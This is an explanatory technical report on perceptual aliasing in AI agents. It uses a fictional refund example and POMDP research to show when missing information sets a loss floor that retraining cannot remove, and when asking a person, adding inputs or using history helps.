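# When an AI agent should ask for help instead of being retrained

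## An agent that cannot tell two situations apart

An AI agent is a program that receives information, takes an action, receives the result, and continues this way until its task ends. Many agents now run on large language models (networks trained on vast amounts of text) and act by calling software tools, such as one that looks up an order or issues a payment. An agent rarely has access to all the information relevant to its task. Sometimes the missing information determines which action is right, so two cases that call for opposite actions reach the agent as the same text. Researchers have studied decisions of this kind since the 1960s, first in operations research and later in AI, under the name of partial observability. When an agent gets such cases wrong, the people who run it can train it further or have it stop and ask someone who has the missing information.

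The following example and its numbers are fictional. An AI agent answers refund requests sent by message to a chain of shops that sells both online and over the counter. It can read the customer's message and the online order record, but not the ledger where shop staff record refunds paid at the counter. In one common kind of request, the customer reports a faulty item, and the order record confirms the purchase and shows no refund. Of these requests, 80% are genuine. In the other 20%, a shop has already refunded the customer, who has forgotten or is trying again. The messages read the same either way. Paying a second refund costs the company 100, while refusing a genuine customer costs it 40 in complaints and lost business. The agent can also ask a clerk who can see the ledger, at a cost of 8 for the clerk's time and the customer's wait.

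*Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes real customer-service agents that verify an order, confirm that the wrong item arrived and issue the refund themselves. According to Amazon, they turn to a person only when a transaction exceeds the company's pre-approved refund limit or requires human judgment. An agent can easily apply a refund limit because it can see the amount. But the limit would do little for the fictional chain, where a modest request falls under it whether or not a shop has already paid.

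In this report, the *situation*, or state, is how things stand, including what the agent cannot see, such as whether a shop has already paid in the example. An *observation* is what the agent receives at one moment, such as the message together with the order record. The *history* is all the observations and actions so far in the current task. If the agent asks for a photograph of the faulty item and the customer sends one, both the request and the photograph join the history. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into an action, or into a probability for each action. It is usually a trained network, and is unrelated to the shop's written returns policy. A *policy update* is any change to that rule by further training, also called "retraining" or "fine-tuning". Connecting the agent to the ledger would not be a policy update, because it changes what the agent receives and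 leaves the rule as it was.

A policy may give the right result for one customer and the wrong result for the next, so the usual measure is its *expected cost*, which is the cost in each situation times the probability of that situation, added up over all situations. Paying every request of this kind costs 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, while refusing every one costs 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 32.

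| Situation | Share of requests | Pay | Refuse | Ask the clerk, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 80% | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Already refunded at the counter | 20% | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Expected cost | | 20 | 32 | 8 |

The last column assumes that the clerk always reads the ledger correctly and that the agent acts on the answer.

### The standard model

Researchers usually describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce them with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but its sensors and movements are unreliable, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the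 seventh. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

A POMDP has six parts. For the refund agent they are as follows.

- *S*, the set of states: genuine, already refunded, and a final state for a closed case.
- *A*, the set of actions: pay, refuse, ask the clerk.
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the transition probability: how likely action *a* in state *s* is to lead to state *s′*. Asking the clerk leaves the state as it was, while paying or refusing closes the case.
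- *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. Costs enter as negative rewards, so paying an already refunded customer has a reward of −100 and asking has a reward of −8 in either state.
- *Ω*, the set of observations: the message with its order record, and the two answers the clerk can give.
- *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), the observation probability: how likely the agent is to receive observation *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*. With a reliable clerk, the answer matches the ledger with probability 1.

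The agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Long tasks usually use a discount factor between 0 and 1 to give later rewards less weight, but a refund case is short enough not to need one.

If every observation revealed the state, the model would reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process, and the agent would need only a rule from states to actions. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) writes this special case by making the observations identical to the states. When observations don't always reveal the state, the crudest substitute is a policy that uses only the latest observation, written π(*a* | *o*), the probability of action *a* given observation *o*. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the robot would then do the same thing in every place that looks the same. When different situations produce the same observation, it is called perceptual aliasing.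 A policy can do better by using the whole history *h*, written π(*a* | *h*). The robot that remembers taking the lift to the seventh floor knows which northeast corner it is in.

Tests of customer-service agents have the same structure. In the retail part of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent handles returns, exchanges and cancellations for a customer played by a second language model. The order database is hidden from both, and the agent can read or change it only through its tools. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) divides the hidden state of these tasks into the contents of the database and the customer's circumstances and wishes, which may come out gradually during the conversation. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a banking benchmark, the agent must likewise infer the state of the accounts from tool results and messages. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang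 and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in regulated services such as insurance and healthcare, with a simulated customer who replies from private facts that the agent never receives directly.

These benchmarks hide the state, as the refund example does, but they let the agent find out what it needs by looking it up or asking the customer. Yao and colleagues reworked their customer instructions until each task had only one correct outcome. An agent that fails there has often failed to collect information it could have obtained, or has misapplied a rule. The refund agent has no tool that opens the ledger, and it cannot learn what the ledger contains by reading the order record more carefully.

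### Belief, and how evidence changes it

An agent that cannot see the state can still assign a probability to each possible state. Its *belief*, *b*(*s*), is the probability it should assign to state *s* given its history. When the refund agent has read a message of the common kind and done nothing else, its belief is 0.8 for genuine and 0.2 for already refunded.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a good choice depends partly on how unsure the agent is, so they reject acting only on the most probable state as a general method. A lost robot, for example, may do best to read a map or ask for directions before it moves. In the refund case, "genuine" is the most probable state at both 80% and 99%, but paying has an expected cost of 20 at 80% and 1 at 99%.

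Each new action and observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum adjusts the old belief for any change the action has made to the world. The factor *O* then weights each state by the probability of the new observation in that state. The division rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the refund agent could ask the customer one more question, "Have you been to one of our shops about this item?" Suppose 60% of already refunded customers would answer yes, as would the 10% of genuine customers who went to a shop and got nothing. Asking doesn't change the ledger, so the agent starts from its earlier belief of 0.2 that the customer was already refunded. After a "yes", the weight on already refunded is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the weight on genuine is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Dividing 0.12 by their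 sum, 0.20, gives a belief of 0.6 that a shop has already paid. Paying now has an expected cost of 60 and refusing has one of 16, so refusing becomes the better choice. After a "no", the weights are 0.08 and 0.72, the belief in an earlier refund falls to 0.1, and paying remains the better choice.

The answer changed the agent's belief only because the two groups of customers would answer differently. If both groups said yes equally often, the update would multiply both weights by the same factor, which would cancel in the division and leave the belief at 0.8 and 0.2. Likewise, the wording of the original message is equally likely from either kind of customer, so the agent learns nothing about the ledger by rereading the message.

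A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so an agent that had one could discard the history and choose its actions from the belief alone. Language-model agents seldom work this way. *PABU* (2026) explains that nobody has the exact probabilities for their environments, so the standard agent reads its whole history as a prompt that starts with the user's request and grows with every step. Any weighing of evidence happens inside the network and may be less accurate than applying Bayes' rule.

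In this model, asking is an action like any other. It carries a penalty, and its benefit comes from the observation that follows. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, illustrate this with a person facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. The person may open a door or, for a small penalty, listen for the tiger, which identifies the correct side 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one sound from the left raises the belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The best strategy in their version is to listen until one side has produced two more sounds than the other, then open the opposite door. When they reduced the penalty for meeting the tiger, the best strategy was to listen once, and when they reduced it further, not to listen at all. Less reliable hearing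 called for more listening.

### The possible responses

Suppose the company finds that its agent keeps paying people whom the shops have already paid. It can leave the policy alone and accept an average cost of 20 on these requests, or retrain the policy on the cases that went wrong. It can give the agent more information by connecting it to the ledger or letting it remember more, though *Belief Memory* (2026) warns that existing memory systems store uncertain inferences as settled facts, so "probably genuine" would come back later as "genuine". It can let the agent abstain, which means declining to decide at a cost that does not depend on who takes over. It can let the agent ask the clerk in the middle of the task and then carry on. It can let the agent defer, which means handing the clerk the whole decision, so that the clerk's mistakes count in the result. Or it can put a monitor in front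 of the agent, a separate component that decides which cases go to a person.

The best response depends on the case. In the refund example, asking the clerk seems best because it costs 8 rather than 20, but this assumes that the clerk never errs and has time for every request. Companies do try to limit referrals to staff. The new Amazon features that Wheatley describes include tools for finding agents that pass too many cases to people. The ranking also depends on the mix of requests. If shops had already paid only 5% of these customers, paying everyone would cost 5 on average, while asking the clerk each time would still cost 8.

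## Perceptual aliasing and the loss no training removes

Retraining changes nothing but the policy, so it can correct a mistake only if another policy would avoid it with the same inputs. No such policy exists for some of the refund agent's mistakes, and a short calculation gives the loss they cause.

### What perceptual aliasing means

Two situations are aliased when the same observation can come from either. In POMDP notation, the observation *o* has a nonzero probability in both states, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The overlap may be partial, as with a "yes" to the question about visiting a shop, or complete, as with the original refund message.

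Whitehead and Ballard named perceptual aliasing in a conference paper, *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*, and later described it at length in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991). They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. Their program had to learn to pick up and stack colored blocks. It received 20 bits of information, most of them about the objects under two movable markers, instead of a description of the whole pile. Two different piles produced the same 20 bits when the markers sat on similar blocks. One pile could also produce different bits, depending on where the markers were.

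Whitehead and Ballard's term covered both effects. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) uses it only for situations that look the same but require different responses. In Chrisman's example, a robot can see only what is in front of it, but the right move depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it.

The wider meaning includes much harmless aliasing. The refund agent cannot see which warehouse packed the item, but a genuine customer should get the money back whichever it was. Whitehead and Ballard point out that such aliasing can even be useful, because it reduces a huge number of situations to a few that matter for the task. Aliasing is harmful when no single action is best in every situation that could have produced the observation, and harmless otherwise. The refund agent's inability to tell a genuine customer from one already refunded is harmful,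 because paying is the only best action for the first and refusing is the only best action for the second.

An agent that is still learning can go wrong even when the situations it confuses have the same best action. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a row of positions with a reward at the right-hand end. Moving right is best everywhere, but two positions look the same, although one is two steps from the reward and the other is five. A standard learning algorithm that started with the policy of always moving right drifted away from it because it averaged the values of these two positions. They therefore call an observation "consistent" only if the situations that produce it share both the best action and its value.

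Their remedy was to let the program learn where to look. It shifted its markers several times after each move and learned to rely on views that proved consistent. They state that the method assumes every situation has at least one consistent view. The refund agent sees only the message and the order record, so it has no view that separates its two kinds of customer.

### The lower bound in the refund example

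Without the clerk, the agent must either pay or refuse. For requests of the common kind, a policy that reads only the observation is then fully described by one number, the probability *p* that it pays. Even a network with billions of adjustable weights produces the same *p* for both kinds of customer, because it receives the same text from both. Training can raise or lower *p*, but it cannot produce one *p* for genuine customers and another for the rest.

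The expected cost per request is

0.8 × 40 × (1 − *p*) + 0.2 × 100 × *p* = 32 − 12*p*

Always paying (*p* = 1) costs 20, always refusing (*p* = 0) costs 32, and every mixture falls between them. No update to an observation-only policy can therefore bring the cost below 20. An agent that could read the ledger would pay the genuine customers, refuse the others and incur no cost.

The same reasoning works for any number of situations and actions. Write *b*(*s*) for the probability of situation *s* once the agent has received the observation, and *C*(*s*, *a*) for the cost of action *a* in that situation. Then

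lowest cost from the observation alone = minₐ Σₛ *b*(*s*) *C*(*s*, *a*)

lowest cost with full sight = Σₛ *b*(*s*) minₐ *C*(*s*, *a*)

The upper line uses the same action in every situation, while the lower line allows a different one in each, so the upper figure can never be smaller. The two are equal when a single action is best in every possible situation, which is the harmless case again. Choosing randomly among actions doesn't help, because the resulting loss is an average of their losses, which cannot be below the smallest of them.

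An update that lowers the cost from one type of customer raises the cost from the other, because genuine customers cost 40 × (1 − *p*) each and already refunded ones cost 100 × *p*. Suppose the company retrains the agent on its double payments and *p* falls from 1 to 0.7. Double payments drop by 30%, which may look like progress if the company counts only those, but the average cost rises from 20 to 23.6.

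More data would not lower the bound either. Ten thousand more requests, each with the ledger entry attached during training, would make the estimate of the 20% share more exact, but the agent still could not tell which of tomorrow's customers belong to that share.

The bound depends on the mix of customers. If a share *q* of them have already had their money, always paying costs 100*q* and always refusing costs 40 × (1 − *q*), and the bound is the smaller of the two. It is zero when all customers are of the same kind and peaks at about 28.6 when *q* is two sevenths, where the two costs are equal.

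This assumes that the messages are the same for both kinds of customer. If people who had already received a refund tended to describe the fault more vaguely, a better-trained policy could learn the difference and bring the loss below 20. The loss can be calculated only after someone has established which facts the observation leaves out.

### When one action affects the next situation

A refund request ends after one decision. In longer tasks, a wrong action can leave the agent in a situation where it goes wrong again, and the losses accumulate. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows this in an example with only two situations, two actions (A and B) and one observation. Both situations look the same, so the agent can't tell them apart by looking. A is the right action in one situation and B in the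 other. The right action gives a reward of *R* and moves the agent to the other situation. The wrong action gives a reward of −*R* and leaves the agent where it was.

If *R* = 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, each reward counts for nine tenths as much as it would have one step earlier. An agent that could see its situation would then earn 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The other totals depend on whether the agent's first action happens to be right.

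| Policy | First action right | First action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full sight of the situation | 10 | (never wrong) |
| Same action every time | −8 | −10 |
| Coin flip at every step | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Alternate between A and B | 10 | 8 |

An agent that always chooses A earns 1 if it starts where A is right. It then moves to the situation where A is wrong and stays there, losing 1 at every later step. Those losses add up to 9 after discounting, for a total of −8. An agent that flips a coin is right half the time in either situation, so its expected reward is zero at each step. An agent that alternates may choose the wrong action first and lose 1. Since a wrong action leaves the situation unchanged, every later action is right, for a total of −1 + 9 = 8.

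Singh and colleagues draw four conclusions from this example, labelled Facts 1 to 4. Fact 1 is that confusing just two situations can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The gap between full sight and the best fixed action is 2γ*R*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which comes to 18 here. Raising *R* to 100 increases the gap to 1,800, but this is partly a change of units, since the achievable gains also grow 100-fold. Lengthening the task is a more telling test. With *R* at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, full sight earns 100 and the best fixed action earns −98, so an agent that cannot see its situation loses almost as much as a sighted one gains.

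By Fact 2, the best random policy can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed one. Here, a coin flip scores 8 more than always choosing the same action. By Fact 3, even the best random policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with access to the full state, and here it scores 10 less. By Fact 4, the best policy may have to change over time, as the alternating one does.

Choosing at random helps here, unlike in the refund case, because the agent's policy affects which situation it is in. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability *p*. If *p* is high, it leaves the A-situation quickly and then spends most of its time where A is wrong. Its long-run average reward per step is 4*p*(1 − *p*) − 1, which is −1 at either extreme and 0 at *p* = 0.5. This curve is highest in the middle, whereas the refund agent's cost was a straight line, which always has its best point at an end.

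Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, describe a maze in which two cells look the same to the agent, but it should go east from one and west from the other. A memoryless policy that always makes the same choice in these cells keeps the agent in a loop, so it never reaches the reward. An agent that chooses randomly between east and west eventually reaches it. They also prove a limit on how much randomness memoryless policies need, which depends on the number of actions and the number of ambiguous observations, not on the rewards. If no observation is ambiguous, the best policy need not randomize.

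In another of Montúfar and colleagues' examples, two situations again look the same, but the action that earns a large reward in one brings a large penalty in the other, and vice versa. A third action carries a moderate penalty in both and leads somewhere safe. An agent that could tell the situations apart would never take this third action, but one that can't may do best to take it every time. Asking the clerk is similar. It carries a penalty of 8 with either kind of customer, so it is never the best action for an agent that can read the ledger, but it is better than paying or refusing without knowing which kind of customer is asking.

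The alternating policy only requires the agent to remember its last action, and this helps more than any amount of randomness. It works because, in this example, each right action makes the other action right next time. Refund customers arrive independently, so what the agent did for the last customer doesn't help it predict what the next one needs. Neither randomness nor a record of its own past actions brings the refund agent below 20.

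### Finding the best policy without memory

A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation. Singh and colleagues concede that the only reason to restrict the search to fixed memoryless policies is to save computation, and the saving is limited.

van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, credit Littman with the proof, in 1994, that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Kaelbling (1996) adds that even the best mapping from observations to actions can perform very poorly. In Kaelbling's example of an agent trying to reach a printer, any such mapping without randomness takes an infinite number of steps on average.

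Allowing randomness does not make the search easier. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) shows that finding the best action probabilities is NP-hard even for an agent that ignores its observations and draws every action from the same fixed distribution. The problem is therefore also NP-hard for random policies that use the latest observation.

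Giving an agent unlimited memory can make it even harder to determine what the agent can achieve. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) examines whether an agent can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. With a fixed limit on memory, this question is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Without the limit, it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case.

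The difficulty is that changing what the agent does early in a task changes which situations lie behind the observations it receives later, so a choice that was best before may no longer be. van Zuijlen and Antunes deal with this by improving the policy at one time step, updating their estimates, and then moving to the neighboring step. They prove that no such change makes the policy worse and that the process ends at a local optimum, a policy that no change at a single step can improve. A policy that differs at several steps may still be better.

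In practice their method is fast. One small test problem had two actions, four observations and six steps, which allows 16,777,216 different policies. They could check all of these and confirm that their method had found the best one after 11 changes. With ten actions, 20 observations and 20 steps, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ policies, far too many to check. On a problem with 200 hidden states and 50 observations, their method reached a policy in 0.7 seconds. A more common technique, which adjusts all the probabilities a little at a time, took 516 seconds to find the same one. These problems were randomly generated and much smaller than anything a language-model agent faces.

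Memoryless policies can also do better than the worst cases suggest. Van Zuijlen and Antunes report that a 2023 method by Cohen and Parmentier came within 20% of the best achievable value on 60% of a large set of benchmark problems. Based on these results, they doubt that random policies generally beat fixed ones. They prefer fixed policies because predictable behavior is important when safety matters.

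Better search brings an agent's loss closer to the lower bound but never below it. So when a memoryless policy performs badly, its developers need to know whether a better one exists or they have already reached the limit of what its observations allow.

### Situations that look almost the same

Exact aliasing is rare with cameras, because two images almost never match in every pixel. Robots more often face a looser version, in which slightly different inputs call for very different actions. *Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this soft aliasing. For example, when a robot folding laundry has just lost its grip on a corner of a garment, its cameras show nearly the same picture as when it has just taken hold.

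A trained network usually responds smoothly to its input, so small changes in the input cause limited changes in the output. The theorem in *Value as Memory* turns this into a lower bound, using these quantities:

- ε, the distance between the two inputs as the policy represents them internally.
- Δ, the distance between the right actions in the two situations. For two single movements this is the ordinary distance between them. Where several movements are acceptable, each situation has a probability distribution over actions, and Δ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to obtain the other.
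- *L*, a limit on how sharply the policy responds. If two inputs are a distance ε apart, the policy's outputs are at most *L*ε apart.

The theorem states that in at least one of the two situations, the policy's error is no smaller than

½ (Δ − *L*ε)

or zero if that is negative. The proof takes one line. To get from the right action in one situation to the right action in the other, one can go by way of the policy's two outputs. The whole distance Δ is then at most the error in the first situation, plus *L*ε, plus the error in the second. The two errors must add up to at least Δ − *L*ε, so the larger is at least half of that.

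Suppose a robot should open its gripper to 10 centimeters in one situation and close it completely in the other, so Δ = 10. If ε = 0.5 and *L* = 4, the outputs can differ by at most 2 centimeters, and the robot misses by at least 4 centimeters in one of the situations. If the inputs were identical, ε would be 0 and the bound would rise to 5 centimeters, which is the error of a robot that always opens its gripper halfway.

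Yu and colleagues also prove a version for situations that are not equally common. If the first accounts for a share α of cases, the average squared error is at least α(1 − α)(Δ − *L*ε)². In the gripper example with α = 0.8, this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 8² = 10.24. A policy reaches that minimum by being 1.6 centimeters off in the common situation and 6.4 centimeters off in the rare one. Training that minimizes average squared error will therefore make the policy err more in the rare situation.

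An additional input can reduce the bound by moving the two situations further apart. If a new signal differs by 1.2 between them, the distance between the full inputs becomes √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3, and the bound falls from 4 to 2.4 centimeters. The bound reaches zero once the signal differs by about 2.45.

Training can help more with soft aliasing than with exact aliasing. The theorem holds for a given *L* and a given internal representation, and training can change both. A policy can learn to separate inputs it used to treat alike by responding more sharply or by representing the detail that distinguishes them more prominently, although a sharper response also makes it more sensitive to sensor noise. If ε is exactly zero, no value of *L* can separate the inputs.

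Yu and colleagues tested the benefit of an added input on a real robot with three tasks: assembling a cardboard box, folding laundry, and building a toy bus from magnetic blocks. A separate network estimated task progress from recent camera images. Along with its usual inputs, the policy received the network's last four estimates, which showed whether the work was advancing, stalled or going backwards. They compared this with the same method without the estimates, averaging success rates over the last three saved versions of each policy. They also ran the finished policies with estimates from an older version of the progress network.

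| Task | With progress estimates | Without | With outdated estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box assembly | 96.7% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| Laundry folding | 88.9% | 48.9% | 68.9% |
| Magnetic bus assembly | 76.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

The added input raised the success rate by 29.4 percentage points on average, with gains in all three tasks. The samples were small, with 10 to 20 attempts per round of training, and results for laundry folding without the estimates varied widely from one saved version to the next. Human reviewers who did not know which method they were watching also judged that the robot recovered from its mistakes more often with the estimates. The recovery rate rose from 59% to 86% for laundry and from 7% to 33% for the bus.

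The test with outdated estimates is the most informative because it kept the policy the same and changed only its input. Success fell in every task. In one laundry case, the robot had just regrasped the garment's seams. Given identical images, the policy kept the gripper closed with the current estimates and began to open it with the outdated ones. The policy had learned to rely on the progress estimates, so a poor estimate could cause wrong actions. With an even older version of the progress network, success at box and bus assembly fell slightly below that of the robot with no estimates.

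The progress network used only the robot's own cameras, so the robot had already received the information that distinguished the confusing situations, but the policy needed it in a usable form. Such a summary would not help the refund agent, because the ledger entry is not in any message or order record it has received.

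## Telling true ambiguity from missing data or missing memory

When an agent keeps getting one kind of case wrong, its developers see the errors and perhaps a low confidence score. No policy update can remove the cause of the refund agent's double payments. Three other faults look much the same to developers, but further training can fix them, sometimes only after a change to the network or the training data.

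### Four causes of the same errors

The refund agent suffers from missing information, meaning that neither its latest observation nor its history separates the two kinds of customer.

Failing to use the conversation history is a different fault. Suppose the agent asks whether the customer has been to a shop, and the customer answers yes and then sends a photograph of a broken kettle. The "yes" raised the probability of an earlier refund to 60%, so the agent should refuse. A policy that uses only the latest message would grant the refund because of the photograph. If the network takes in the whole conversation but has learned to disregard most of it, retraining can fix the fault. If it takes in only the latest message, the developers have to add the earlier ones to its input before retraining it.

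An input may also be unfamiliar. Suppose the company starts marking some order records "R7" to show that it has already sent a replacement. The agent should refuse refunds on these orders, and it can see the code, but no training example contained it. Retraining the agent on requests with the code fixes this.

Finally, the training data may never have separated two goals, even though the agent's inputs are enough to tell them apart. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents could still see it but generally ignored it and ran to the end.

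Retraining repairs this fault if the new data separates the goals. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it lay. But a few such levels may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that if training stops within 1% of the best possible average score, and no more than 1% of the levels separate the goals, it can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. They recommend training on the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best one. This requires levels that separate the goals and a reward that is correct on them.

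Confidence scores are a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous or the model lacks a fact. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single correct answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one was too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty on five models, and rated each method on how well it picked out bad answers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the single-answer questions alone, the methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64. With the vague questions mixed in, every method did worse, and scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.45. Low confidence may mean that the model lacks a fact or that the user left one out, and these call for different responses.

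### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

An older distinction in statistics, between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, seems to fit this problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the second. They therefore describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible. In machine learning, "irreducible" usually means that the uncertainty remains no matter how many examples one collects with the same input variables.

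Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on which inputs are available. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that a roll of a fair die is pure chance if nobody gathers further variables, but would be predictable if someone could measure every relevant physical quantity. Similarly, the refund agent's 20% risk is irreducible only while the agent can't see the ledger. Once the company connects it, the agent has the missing fact, and retraining can help it learn that an entry for the same item calls for a refusal, while an entry for another item on the same order does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a general tradeoff in which extra inputs reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

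Whether more data helps also depends on where it comes from. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example that can be pictured as two rooms. The first room has a fair coin, and the second has a coin that always lands on the same side, though the learner doesn't know which side. After a million tosses in the first room, the learner can still only guess that side at even odds, but a single toss in the second room would reveal it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into a part that no further data removes, a part that more of the same data removes, and a part that only data from elsewhere removes. The refund agent's uncertainty about the ledger is the first kind, and its uncertainty about the R7 code is the second. CoinRun is an example of the third, since a million more levels with the coin at the end would teach the agent nothing about which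 goal to pursue.

In practice, the last two overlap. Young shows that when only a small share of the data is informative, the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one request in 10,000 carries the R7 code, collecting another 10,000 at random yields one useful example on average. Searching the records for the code would take much less work.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction for models that may decline to answer, between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A model rejects a case as ambiguous when it cannot recover the right answer for inputs of that kind, and as novel when the input is too unlike its training examples. A novelty check would flag the first R7 records, but it would never flag the common refund request, because the agent has seen thousands like it.

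Ambiguity rejection covers more than irreducible uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues also include cases in which the model is too simple, such as when a developer fits a straight boundary to classes separated by a curve. More data won't help in those cases, but training a more flexible model may.

Several researchers now doubt that the two-way division is sound. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists nine schools of thought, some of which contradict each other. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study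 of twelve methods that output a number for each kind. The rank correlation between the two numbers was between 0.8 and 0.999, so they carried nearly the same information.

The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is even less clear when an agent can ask questions. The refund agent can't reduce its uncertainty from the conversation so far, but it can by asking the clerk.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two labels cannot cover all the quantities researchers have attached to them. They propose starting from the decision and defining uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. The value of a piece of information is then how much it is expected to reduce that loss. For the refund agent, the uncertainty is the lower bound of 20, and seeing the ledger is expected to remove all of it.

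These objections apply more to the labels than to the practical question. A developer needs to know whether more examples, different examples, a longer memory or a new input would remove the agent's uncertainty, but can leave open whether that uncertainty is "really" aleatoric.

### When the answer is in the history

An agent that doesn't use its history can easily seem to be missing information, because each observation is ambiguous on its own. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AliasBench, a set of 12 simulated robot tasks, to study this problem. In one task, a robot moves a slice of bread from a plate to a skillet and later back to the plate. A camera frame of the gripper holding the bread could come from either half of the task. In another, the robot carries a phone between a stand and a flat pad, and the right destination depends on where it picked the phone up. Other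 tasks involve passing an object from one arm to the other, or picking up whichever block flashed a moment ago.

Lian and colleagues checked that the frames were ambiguous by using a vision-language model to convert each one into a list of numbers, then looking up its five nearest neighbors. On average, 49.7% of the neighbors belonged to a different intent, meaning the robot should do something else next. A second model gave 51.3%. If a task has two equally common intents, randomly chosen neighbors would give about 50%, so resemblance between frames gave almost no information about what the robot should do next.

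They then trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, all with the same training budget.

| What the policy receives | Average success |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 9.0% |
| Current frame and the last 4 frames | 10.4% |
| Current frame and a memory bank (MemoryVLA) | 14.9% |
| Current frame and 4 frames spread over the last 16 | 28.1% |
| Current frame and a dedicated history encoder (IntentVLA) | 45.8% |

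The camera records 30 frames a second, so the last four frames cover little more than a tenth of a second and are nearly identical. Spreading four frames over the last 16 covers about half a second and almost triples the success rate. The history encoder, a separate network, condenses all 16 frames into a short summary. Putting even eight full frames into the main model used up the training hardware's memory. MemoryVLA, an earlier system, saves space by averaging similar stored entries. Lian and colleagues suspect that this blends moments that look alike but belong to different intents, which would be especially damaging here.

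A policy that sees only the current frame can also contradict itself. These robots plan a short run of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again. If two intents seem equally likely and the policy picks one at random each time, it switches intent at half of its replanning steps, so the robot may start toward the skillet and then turn back toward the plate. Successive plans disagreed 17.6% less with the history encoder than with the four spread-out frames.

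IntentVLA still failed more than half the time. It succeeded in 74.7% of attempts at tasks like the phone one, but in only 17.0% of attempts at tasks that required passing an object between arms. Extending its window from 16 to 24 frames helped with tasks that depend on a brief cue, such as the flashing blocks, but lowered the overall average to 43.7%. Anything that happened before the window began is missing from the policy's input, even though the robot's camera recorded it. Lian and colleagues leave tasks that depend on such events to systems with longer memories.

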